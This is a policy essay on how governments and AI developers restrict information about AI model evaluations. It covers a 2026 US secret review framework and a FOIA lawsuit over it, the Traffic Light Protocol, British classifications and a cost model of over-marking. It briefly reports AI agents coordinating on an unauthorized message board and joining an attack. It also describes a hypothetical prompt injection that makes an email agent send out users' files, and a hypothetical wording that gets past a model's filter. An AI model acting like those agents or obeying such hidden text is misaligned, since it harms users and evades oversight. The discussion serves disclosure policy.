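The California, New York and EU rules on what AI developers may keep confidential are public. The US federal government reviews new models under rules it has not published, and in October 2026 it refused to release the rules under FOIA.

### The order of June 2, 2026

President Donald Trump set up the review in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order calls for a classified set of tests and for a voluntary framework that it does not describe as classified.

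The tests measure "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, so these tests cover fewer dangers than the state laws or the EU code.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organizations, which get early access partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Because the 30 days come before this first limited release, the general public may wait longer.

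The order does not authorize mandatory licensing. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models worldwide. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the framework. Commerce first restored access to one of the models, Mythos 5, only for trusted partners that government agencies had designated. It lifted all the controls on June 30. Commerce acted under a separate legal power, so the suspension did not contradict the order. Still, a developer that saw this might not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review.

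### What the order says about company secrets

A single clause in the order protects the developer's information. The government must meet "appropriate" requirements for keeping the model confidential and secure, guarding against insider threats, protecting intellectual property, and limiting how officials use the model and what they disclose about it. These are sensible subjects to cover, since an official could leak an unreleased model, or an agency could start using a model it was only supposed to test. But the order leaves the details to the framework and gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

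The order gives even less detail about what happens to the results. Agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order does not require anyone to publish anything.

The review may also change what the government can legally keep secret. A developer's own test results would not ordinarily qualify for classification, but the NSA's assessment of the same model could. A developer might therefore learn something important about its own model and be unable to tell its customers. It might also have to leave the assessment out of its report to the EU's AI Office, which the EU code allows when national security law requires the redaction.

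### GOLD EAGLE

The order also called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the government launched on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency.

AI models can now find flaws in software faster than people can fix them, and several organizations may be scanning the same program at once. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates this scanning, confirms that the flaws are real, and helps decide which to fix first and how to distribute the fixes. The White House said in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities,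 but it did not name any participating company or explain the terms of participation.

The flaws should stay confidential until someone fixes them, but companies also need to know who will see what they submit. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concludes that the clearinghouse will succeed only if companies trust it enough to share what they find.

Some of that trust depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. The protections lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, and Congress then extended them twice, most recently to September 30, 2026. In August the Senate voted to extend them again, to December 11, but the House had passed a bill without an extension. Protect Democracy quotes a senior official who said at the launch that, without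 the act, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Companies may be reluctant to share information confidentially if the law that protects them keeps coming up for renewal.

### A framework for participants only

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official declined to describe the contents and told reporters that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

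The next day, officials went over the framework with industry representatives. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies in the process would get the details. Those details presumably include the confidentiality terms that the order promised, so a developer deciding whether to join cannot see how the government would protect its model.

According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are, or who the trusted partners are. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry within the industry that firms the government had not briefed might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. If they did, the secrecy would leave the government with fewer models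 to test.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to four agencies on August 7: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It sued on September 1 and asked the court to make the agencies answer quickly. It argued that developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so the information could be out of date before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

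The science office soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the office had redacted nearly all of them, revealing little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the terms that AI companies received for GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. The cyber director's office answered for all four agencies on October 30. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

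The office did supply a *Vaughn* index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account on an AI news site, goes through the index record by record. The office withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
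| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1 (classified information), 3 (the 2015 cybersecurity act), 5 (internal deliberation and related privileges) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers, mostly e-mails, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

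None of the records appears to contain the terms for GOLD EAGLE, one of the four things Protect Democracy had asked for. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claims by November 6.

### How strong are the claims?

The government's case for withholding is strongest for the draft order. Exemption 5 exists largely to protect drafts and legal advice, and this draft includes discussion with the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. But the government also cited the draft as the record that covers the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If officials have no later document on the subject, the public has only the signed order, in which Trump relied on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without naming a statute.

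The claim for the messages to developers is also plausible, at least for the names. The government says it took the trusted partners' names from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. Companies normally keep such lists private, which is most of what Exemption 4 requires. Hackers could also use a public list to work out where to look for access to a powerful model. However, the decision to clear a particular customer is the government's own, not something a company supplied. The government also says it cannot reasonably separate any part of the 46 pages for release, which is hard to believe for every page unless the messages contain little besides names.

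The government's case for withholding the framework itself looks weakest. Exemption 5 fits the framework poorly because officials had finished the document and taken companies through it. Courts have generally not let agencies use the exemption's protection for deliberations to hide rules they have adopted and apply. The government also invokes a separate privilege for presidential communications, which may be harder to overcome.

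The 2015 act is also an odd fit. It exempts from FOIA the threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government, whereas officials wrote the framework and shared it with companies. Some passages might reproduce information from companies, but this would not obviously justify withholding all seven pages.

Exemption 1 is the most puzzling claim, because the official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. There are several possible explanations:

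- The official may have been wrong or speaking loosely.
- Only part of the document may be classified.
- The government may have classified it later. The 2009 order on classified information allows this even after a FOIA request, if a senior official oversees the decision document by document.

If the framework was already classified when companies saw it, their representatives should have had security clearances. If officials classified it afterwards, they would have to explain why information they had just discussed with industry could now cause the "grave damage to national security" described in their letter. A judge could resolve much of this by reading the seven pages in private, without releasing anything.

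All these claims rest on existing exemptions, so the government did not need section 130f, the Defense Department's proposed exemption, to make them.

### Withholding the rules or withholding a finding

Protect Democracy is asking for the procedure, not the classified tests or the thresholds. It wants to know what the framework requires, who takes part, and how the government decides who gets access. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, makes a similar distinction in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). He accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works".

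The government has defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. The Next Web adds that publishing the framework would show sophisticated adversaries what the government does and doesn't check, and says the critics do not address this argument.

There is a strong argument for keeping the tests secret. If the government published its test questions, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the score would no longer be a reliable measure of the model's abilities. A list of the attacks that the tests omit could help a hostile state. A finding that a particular model can break into a particular kind of system is even more dangerous, at least until somebody fixes the system.

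This is a much weaker argument for hiding the procedure. An attacker gains little from knowing how long a review takes, whether a developer can dispute the result, or what an agency must do with its copy of the model afterwards. Even the rules for Top Secret information are public, and so is the CUI Registry. A few parts of the framework may be harder to sort, such as a threshold within a procedural rule, but officials could redact those and publish the rest.

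The framework is changing, which is a reason to date each version. Agencies regularly publish proposed rules that they expect to change, partly so that people can point out mistakes.

Secret procedures also make favoritism hard to detect. A company that is not a trusted partner cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked connections in the White House. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that deciding such matters in secret was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". There is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners corruptly, but outsiders cannot check without knowing the criteria.

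In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right urged Trump to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the two groups that led the effort, wrote that the framework must be public and that the government should develop it openly.

Protect Democracy contrasts the government's silence with the disclosures that followed the Hugging Face hack in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page report on why its safeguards had failed. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risks, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. An account of a past attack is easier to publish than a test still in use. Even so, the public now has a detailed description of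 how these agents behaved but cannot find out whether the government would check the next model for the same behavior in its review.

### Other federal test results and incident reports

The government was testing models before Trump's order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has voluntary agreements with five developers, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology company. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined later. Tech Jacks Solutions writes that the center has no statutory authority to block a model or disclose its findings, and that businesses that buy AI services do not receive them.

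The center has nevertheless published some results. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models were free to download, so the center could test them without the company's cooperation. It depends more on the developer's goodwill when it tests an unreleased American model, which may make it reluctant to publish results that the developer dislikes.

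Test results that a developer gives to an agency could become CUI, perhaps as proprietary business information or as information about vulnerabilities in computer systems. Neither Trump's order nor Bot Mutiny's account of the index mentions CUI, so it is not publicly clear whether officials mark AI test results this way. A CUI marking would give other agencies familiar rules for storing and sharing the results but would not determine whether the public could obtain them.

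Incident reports raise the same issue. In October a new federal task force told AI developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Without a federal version of California's exemption for such reports, an agency would mostly have to rely on general exemptions to withhold them, such as FOIA's Exemption 4, which depends partly on whether the government promised to keep the report private. A developer's lawyers would probably want that promise in writing before letting engineers describe candidly what went wrong.

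## The Traffic Light Protocol and Britain's security classifications

CUI's troubles might be specific to the US government, because of its size and the many separate laws that define CUI categories, so it helps to compare CUI with two other shared schemes. Computer security teams in many countries use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colored labels that isn't based on any law. The British government cut its six document markings to three in 2014.

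### How the Traffic Light Protocol spread

Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre created the protocol in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The agency protected critical infrastructure and, as the security news site Red Hot Cyber explains, needed to get sensitive information to partners in government and business quickly. *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018), a blog post from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes the intended users as small groups of security teams from different organizations that trusted one another. A standard set of labels let them share a warning without first negotiating terms.

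The post calls national security organizations' marking schemes "relatively useless" for encouraging people to share information. That would be a little too harsh as a description of CUI, which also began as a way to improve sharing.

TLP spread without replacing existing classification systems. *Information Sharing Traffic Light Protocol* (Stikvoort, 2009) adapted it for Trusted Introducer, a network of accredited security teams. Each team could keep its own classification system but also had to recognize the shared colors. US agencies, by contrast, had to replace their old markings with CUI, and many took years to do so.

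The drawback was that organizations applied the colors differently because no single standard existed, according to Red Hot Cyber. It gives no figures, and nobody appears to have counted how often people mislabel information under the protocol. In 2015 an international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), began to standardize the protocol. FIRST's own description, reproduced on dotat.at, says it set up a working group to keep interpretations consistent. The group drafted common definitions in 2016, and Trusted Introducer's teams adopted FIRST's version 1.0 in 2017.

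FIRST now has roughly the same role for TLP as the National Archives has for CUI, but FIRST cannot require anyone to use the labels. Governments use them anyway, and NCSC New Zealand's *Traffic Light Protocol*, for example, refers readers to FIRST for the definitions.

### The labels and who chooses them

Version 2.0, which FIRST released in 2022, has four labels, one with a stricter variant. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines them as follows:

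| Label | Who may have the information |
| --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need to know it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

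In version 1.0, FIRST called the last label WHITE.

The source of the information chooses the label and can add further limits on sharing. Recipients must follow both and need the source's explicit permission to share more widely.

Information with the same label can reach very different numbers of people, depending on who receives it. "Clients" means those to whom the recipient provides cybersecurity services, but for a team with national responsibility it also includes stakeholders and constituents. An AMBER report sent to a small consultancy might reach a dozen companies, while the same report sent to a national cyber agency could reach much of a country's industry.

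The meaning of "community" can also vary. If nobody defines it, recipients should assume it means the cybersecurity community. That default would suit a report about hackers stealing an AI model, but it would be awkward for a finding that a model can help someone grow a virus, because the information could go to network engineers but not to biologists.

### One vulnerability report, from RED to CLEAR

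Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular program that connects AI agents to e-mail. Hidden text in an incoming message can make the agent send the user's files to a stranger.

The researcher first describes the flaw to three of the vendor's employees on a call and labels the conversation RED, so the employees cannot tell the engineer who would have to fix it. They ask for permission to share it, and the researcher sends a written report marked AMBER+STRICT. The vendor can give the report to any of its staff who need it, but to nobody outside the company.

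The fix will take three weeks, and attackers might find the flaw before then. The researcher therefore gives a security firm the report marked AMBER, which lets the firm advise its clients to switch off the e-mail connection. After the clients have had time to do this, the researcher changes the label to GREEN so that makers of similar software can check their own code. These makers can discuss the flaw on a closed mailing list but not on a public website. When the fix is ready, the researcher publishes an advisory marked CLEAR.

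The researcher can release some of the information before the rest. A label can apply to just part of an e-mail, so the instructions for installing the fix could be CLEAR while the working attack code stays AMBER.

All of these changes depend on the researcher. If the researcher lost interest after the second step, the AMBER+STRICT label would stay in force, because TLP has no expiry dates. The vendor could ask for permission to share the report but could not appeal a refusal under TLP, whereas someone who holds a CUI document can challenge the marking and then take the dispute to ISOO.

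### What a color does not control

TLP governs only the sharing of information. FIRST did not design it to set rules on handling or encryption, so a company could obey a RED label and still keep the report on a badly secured laptop. The labels also do not restrict how recipients use the information, so a developer could use what it learned about a rival's model to improve its own products. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, by contrast, allows AI developers to use what they receive only for listed purposes.

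The labels also aren't supposed to affect public-records laws. If the researcher sent the AMBER report to a US agency, the label might help show that the agency had promised to keep it private, but the agency would still need a FOIA exemption to withhold it.

The standard contains no penalties. A recipient who leaks a report risks losing the source's trust and future warnings. That risk is a strong deterrent in a small group whose members know one another, but a weaker one when a recipient could gain more from a single secret than from years of warnings, as an AI developer might if the secret concerned a rival's research. Companies that want to be able to sue over a leak need a contract as well as a label.

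FIRST also allows sources to use RED and AMBER when sharing would put an organization's reputation at risk. Under the CUI rule and the AI laws in California and New York, embarrassment is not a valid reason to withhold information. FIRST's approach is sensible for voluntary sharing, because a company that could not protect its reputation might not tell anyone about its mistakes, but it would be a bad rule for deciding what AI developers should disclose to the public.

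TLP does give sources a reason not to restrict too much. People who volunteer a warning usually want somebody to act on it, and too strict a label makes that harder, as the RED call did in the example. An official who marks a report as CUI rarely suffers if the marking is too strict. But the incentive largely disappears when the law compels a company to share. A developer filing a compulsory incident report may not want anyone beyond the regulator to act on it, and would probably choose the strictest label available.

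### Britain cuts six markings to three

In October 2013, the UK government's press release *Radical overhaul for Whitehall security* announced the first fundamental change to the country's security classifications since the Second World War. The old levels were Unclassified, Protect, Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. From April 2014, more than 700,000 civil servants and military personnel would use only OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET.

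Over-marking was one reason for Britain's reform. Francis Maude, the minister responsible, said there had been "a tendency to over mark documents rather than to manage risk properly". The government wanted staff to use their own judgment instead of choosing a high marking to avoid responsibility. US officials had blamed similar incentives for over-protection, but their reform focused more on making agencies' rules consistent.

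OFFICIAL absorbed Unclassified, Protect, Restricted and part of Confidential, and the government expected it to cover 90% of its business. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, asked in its note *UK* whether the remaining Confidential and Restricted documents would move up to SECRET, since NATO and EU treaties still bound Britain to the old levels. That would have made some documents more secret, although the reform was meant to reduce secrecy.

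Britain no longer has an unclassified level. Everything that people create or handle for the government falls within the system, so an OFFICIAL document could be a canteen menu or a tax record. Readers should be able to infer from a CUI label that somebody had a legal reason to restrict the document, but they can infer very little from "OFFICIAL" by itself.

The government also intended OFFICIAL to keep costs down. It modeled the classification's protections on good commercial practice so that departments could buy ordinary computer systems instead of having special ones built.

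The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications* (2012) explains that the system has no statute of its own but operates within existing laws, including the Official Secrets Acts and the Freedom of Information Act. A minister later told Parliament that the policy was mandatory for departments, according to Parallel Parliament, which reproduces parliamentary questions. Because the markings came from policy, the government could replace all of them on one date. By contrast, CUI's designers had to fit it around hundreds of statutes and regulations they could not rewrite.

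### What auditors found two years later

The National Audit Office's *Protecting information across government* (2016) reports that central government had adopted the new system, but the wider public sector had taken it up inconsistently. The rollout was much faster than that of CUI.

However, in a 2015 poll of the senior officials responsible for information risk across the public sector, only 44% said they knew how to operate effectively within the system. The auditors found departments poorly prepared, despite more than two years of planning and communication. At least 12 teams at the center of government had some responsibility for protecting information, and many issued guidance, so departments were unsure where to go for advice.

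The confusion affected how people handled documents. Some departments treated OFFICIAL as if it meant Unclassified, sending information freely over the internet and using personal e-mail accounts. Others sent it only between encrypted departmental accounts. Because people did not share an understanding of Britain's single official definition, two officials could protect copies of the same OFFICIAL document quite differently, much as two US agencies had done with documents marked FOUO.

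Some information also still needed mid-level protection after the government abolished a middle level. The government had planned a single secure network, called Foxhound, partly to replace 15 separate networks for Confidential information. It was due in April 2014, the month the markings changed, but was running three years late. The National Audit Office found that without Foxhound there was a gap between OFFICIAL and the higher levels, which increased the risk of leaks and meant paying to keep old systems running.

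Nobody could show how much money the reform saved. An early business case used industry figures to estimate savings of £110 million to £150 million a year and called for a more detailed financial case, which the Cabinet Office never produced. The government had also never published what the old system cost to support, so it had no baseline. The auditors' assessment gives no figures for over-marking before or after 2014, although reducing it was one of Maude's stated aims.

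### OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE

Departments could add the word "SENSITIVE" to some OFFICIAL documents to ask for more careful handling. The word was an instruction within OFFICIAL, the lowest of the three levels, but some departments treated it as a fourth level. The Foreign Office acknowledged that some of its staff still equated "SENSITIVE" with the old Restricted marking.

Official guidance tried to keep the extra marking rare. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Government Security Classifications* reproduces advice that almost all personal data belongs in OFFICIAL with no additional marking, and that only very limited circumstances might justify extra controls. This advice is hard for a cautious official handling medical records to follow, because OFFICIAL also covers routine business.

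The auditors found that when staff dealt with organizations that used other systems, they also added markings to match those organizations' labels. These additions made the three-level system less simple.

The Cabinet Office has since revised the policy, including in May 2018 and August 2024, but has kept the three levels. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) bases protection on the harm a leak could do and on how interested hostile actors are likely to be in the information. The UK government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* lists four kinds of standard additional marking: handling instructions, descriptors, prefixes and national caveats. These make the system more complicated than three levels alone, but standard additions are better than ones each department invents.

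### How the UK AI Security Institute handles developers' information

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models, sometimes before release. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the classification policy.

AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its handling rules. All its safety tests follow the government's existing procedures for commercially sensitive information, plus some measures of its own:

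- It divides staff into groups with different access according to their roles. Each group has a list of named members, who see information only if they need it.
- It gives each main AI company one code name and each round of pre-release testing another, and uses these in communications about testing.
- It regularly hires or assigns people to try to break into its systems, so that it can find weaknesses first.

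Unlike TLP, these rules cover storage as well as sharing. The institute does not specify which classification it gives developers' information. Under the general policy the information must be at least OFFICIAL, and it probably carries some additional marking, but the access lists seem more important than the label. A code name also hides the fact that a company has a new model ready for testing, which a classification might not.

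The institute and AI companies both have information to protect. The institute wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests. The AI Safety Institute (2024) kept the details of its methods secret to prevent manipulation, and it planned to publish only a selection of its results. It also wrote that it was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding with national security implications. The government might then be keeping a secret from the company that built the model.

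The institute's first published results, in May 2024, identified five models only as red, purple, green, blue and yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). These colors are unrelated to TLP. Readers could learn what leading models in general could do, but customers could not tell which model had weak safeguards.

The government has not been consistent about disclosing which models the institute tests. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether it had received early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replies that the government does not give "a running commentary" on this, citing commercial and security sensitivities. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister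 told the House of Lords in June that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before launch. It is hard to see why merely disclosing that a test took place should be sensitive for one company's released models and not for another's.

Developers take part voluntarily, so the institute has to keep their trust. The technology department's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), suggested that it could act as a "trusted intermediary" between developers, because competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what they share directly. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI* (2025) promises the institute priority access to the company's models. The memorandum is not legally binding, and it sets no terms for confidential information beyond requiring compliance with data privacy law.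 The parties may have a separate confidentiality agreement, but outsiders cannot check what the institute has promised to keep secret or for how long.

### The three schemes compared

| | CUI | TLP | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels | One label over more than 100 categories | Four labels and one stricter variant | Three levels, plus optional markings |
| Legal force | Executive order and regulation, with a legal basis for each category | None | Government policy, mandatory for departments |
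| Who marks | Agency staff, and contractors where their contracts require it | The source of the information | Government staff, using their own judgment |
| Cost of marking | Can be high for contractors, who must meet a federal security standard | Almost nothing, since the label sets no storage rules | Meant to be low at OFFICIAL, higher above it |
| Reach beyond government | Mainly through contracts and agreements | Anyone who agrees to use it | Public bodies and suppliers that work for the government |

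Britain changed its markings on schedule, largely because it had fewer laws to reconcile them with, so CUI's slow start does not look typical. Confusion about what markings mean once they are in use looks more common. TLP needed an agreed interpretation after more than 15 years of use, and British departments given the same policy disagreed about what OFFICIAL required.

The number of labels seems to matter less than what they require of recipients. A needless GREEN label does little more than stop recipients from publishing the information, while a needless CUI marking may oblige a small company to buy new computer systems. Labels with fewer requirements therefore make over-marking less harmful, but they also provide less protection. An AI developer could reasonably share a warning about a jailbreak under AMBER but refuse to share an unreleased model on the same terms.

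TLP spreads easily across borders and industries because adopting it requires no law, contract or new equipment. The British system can require more of the people it covers, but the auditors found that only a few departments set security standards for their suppliers. A government that wants its rules to apply to information held by private companies has to write them into contracts and check compliance, which contractors have found to be the most expensive part of CUI.

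## Testing a single scheme on AI safety information

People who restrict information rarely bear the cost if the restriction turns out to be unnecessary. That is true of most of the schemes compared so far:

| Scheme | Who decides to restrict | Who loses if the restriction is unnecessary | Main check on the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUI | Agency staff, within approved categories | Other agencies, contractors and the public | Anyone authorized to hold the document can challenge the marking |
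| Frontier Model Forum's biology tiers | The developer | Researchers, other developers and the public | A suggested time limit, for vulnerabilities only |
| California and New York laws | The developer, on listed grounds | The public | The developer must justify each redaction |
| EU act and code | The developer, for the public version | The public | The AI Office has the full version |
| Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) | The source of the information | Recipients, and the source if it wanted someone to act | The source's own wish for a response |
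| British classifications | Government staff | Other officials and the public | Most business stays at the lowest level |

None of these schemes has every check. CUI allows challenges, but staff need not explain in writing why a particular document needs protection. None of the six sets a general maximum period for restrictions. A single scheme for AI safety information could combine the checks or copy only the common label.

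### One finding under the present rules

Suppose that a large Californian developer tests whether a new model can help people work with a dangerous virus. The developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its report has four parts:

- a headline result: the model poses a high risk without its safeguards and a moderate risk with them
- the method: testers gave the model extra training and laboratory software, then compared people who used it with people who did not
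- a threat model: a step-by-step account of how a small group could use the model to start an outbreak
- an exploitable flaw: a way of wording requests that gets past the model's filter

In December 2026, these audiences would receive roughly the following:

| Part | Public | Other developers and trusted experts | California officials | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
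| Method | Outline | Details, if the developer agrees | Outline | Details, including how testers got the model's best performance |
| Threat model | General description | Full version, if the developer agrees and the threat is not among the most severe | General description | Whatever supports the developer's judgment of the risk |
| Exploitable flaw | Nothing specific until it is fixed | Details only for those who need to act | Nothing specific | Details, as a limitation of the safeguards |

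The third column follows the Frontier Model Forum's nonbinding guidelines. The Forum recommends keeping the detailed methods of a study like this one, which compares people with and without the model, private or within trusted networks. It would let those networks know that some model has a flaw of this kind, as long as they could not tell which model or how to exploit it. That is enough to prompt other developers to test their own filters, but they would not know what to look for.

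Officials in California, where the developer is based, would learn only what is public. The AI Office would learn almost everything. US federal agencies might get the whole report through a voluntary agreement, but the review that President Trump set up in June 2026 covers only cyber capabilities.

Developers' promises to governments do not reliably fill such gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework, whose wording matches Google DeepMind's, at 50% for sharing evaluation results. Under that framework, the developer decides what to tell governments and does not commit to publishing evaluation reports when it deploys a model.

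### The same finding under a CUI-style scheme

Suppose that these governments adopted a scheme modeled on CUI and required developers to use it. A public registry would list categories such as evaluation methods, biological threat models and unfixed vulnerabilities. Evaluation methods would get default protection, like CUI Basic, while the threat models and vulnerabilities would have their own rules, like CUI Specified.

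| Part | Marking | Public | Other developers and experts | Government agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline result | None, because no category covers it | Yes, if the developer publishes it or a law requires publication | Same as the public | Same as the public |
| Method | Basic | Outline, on the same condition | Can receive details for an approved purpose, if their computers are secure enough | Can receive details for an approved purpose |
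| Threat model | Specified | General description, on the same condition | Those whom the category's rules allow | Those responsible for biosecurity |
| Exploitable flaw | Specified, with an end date | Nothing specific before the end date | Developers with the same flaw | Those that need to act |

The biggest improvement would be that everyone who receives the threat model knows the rules for it. A virologist who got one copy from the developer and another from a government would not have to work out whether the two had different conditions.

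But under a scheme that followed the final CUI rule, which only recommends sharing, the developer could still refuse to give the virologist a copy. A marking scheme can also establish that the headline result needs no protection, but only a disclosure law can make the developer publish it.

The result also depends on marking the four parts separately. The Task Force on Controlled Unclassified Information saw some value in marking individual portions of documents, but it described a "system-high" marking too, which labels a whole computer system according to the most restricted information in it. If the developer marked its evaluation database that way, the headline result would get the same label as the flaw. Staff would then need to separate them before publishing anything, and a busy team might not do so.

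### A simple model of the decision to restrict

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. It covers only findings that could help someone do harm and leaves out commercial secrecy and embarrassment as reasons for confidentiality.

Let *p* be the probability that publishing a finding leads to serious harm, and *L* the size of the harm, so that *pL* is the expected harm. Let *k* be the private cost of marking, such as the time it takes to restrict the finding. Let *B* be the public benefit of disclosure. The person who marks the finding restricts it when:

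*pL* > *k*

Society pays the cost of marking too, but it also loses the benefit of disclosure, so it would restrict the finding only when:

*pL* > *k* + *B*

If *p* = 1%, *L* = 100, *k* = 0.5 and *B* = 3, the expected harm is 1. This is more than the 0.5 in effort that restriction takes, so the marker restricts the finding. But the effort and the lost benefits together come to 3.5, so restriction leaves society with a net loss of 2.5.

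The marker makes the same mistake with every finding whose expected harm is between 0.5 and 3.5. The marker ignores *B* because other people receive it, so the mistake happens even when nobody is lazy or dishonest.

Simpler marking lowers *k*. The Task Force wanted automated tools with drop-down menus, which would make marking quicker. If *k* falls to 0.1, the marker also restricts findings with expected harm between 0.1 and 0.5, all of which society would want published.

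In this example, easier marking saves 0.4 in effort on each finding that the marker would have restricted anyway. But if the marker now restricts a finding with an expected harm of 0.3, which they would previously have published, the net loss is 2.8 (0.1 + 3 − 0.3). The scheme would have to save effort on seven other findings to make up for that loss.

### Adding justification, challenge and expiry

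A scheme can make marking simple and still require the marker to defend the decision. Suppose that writing a justification takes effort worth 0.6. Suppose also that the marker has a 20% chance of losing a challenge, and that losing would cause embarrassment worth 2.5. The expected cost of a challenge is then 0.5:

| Rule | Marker restricts above | Society would restrict above | Decision when expected harm is 1 |
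| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rule | 0.5 | 3.5 | Restrict |
| Simpler marking | 0.1 | 3.1 | Restrict |
| Simpler marking with a written justification | 0.7 | 3.7 | Restrict |
| The same, with a possible challenge | 1.2 | 3.7 | Publish |

The justification discourages some restrictions, but the gap between the marker and society remains 3 because both lose the time spent writing it. The justification may do more good by changing the marker's estimate of *p*. Someone who has to describe how a criminal would use a finding may realize that it would not help the criminal much.

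The possibility of a challenge narrows the gap to 2.5, because losing one would embarrass the marker without a comparable loss to everyone else. The table ignores the time a challenge takes. The effect should be strongest where it is most useful, on markers without a good reason for the restriction, because they are more likely to lose. But the chance of losing depends on whether anyone who sees the finding has a reason to object.

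Expiry makes the marker decide again whether to keep the restriction. Suppose that after a year the developer has fixed most of the flaw, and the expected harm has fallen to 0.2. Without an end date, the restriction continues because removing it takes effort. With an end date, keeping the restriction requires the marker to repeat the effort *k*. If that effort is still 0.5, the marker lets the restriction lapse. If renewal takes only 0.1, the marker renews it, and the end date has no effect. Renewal should therefore require a new justification.

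The model also assumes that the marker cares about all the harm a leak would cause. A company that expected to bear only 5% of the harm would count an expected harm of 5 as 0.25 and publish the finding, although restricting it would be better for society. Making restriction more burdensome would worsen that mistake, so a scheme that discourages over-restriction also needs liability or penalties for careless disclosure.

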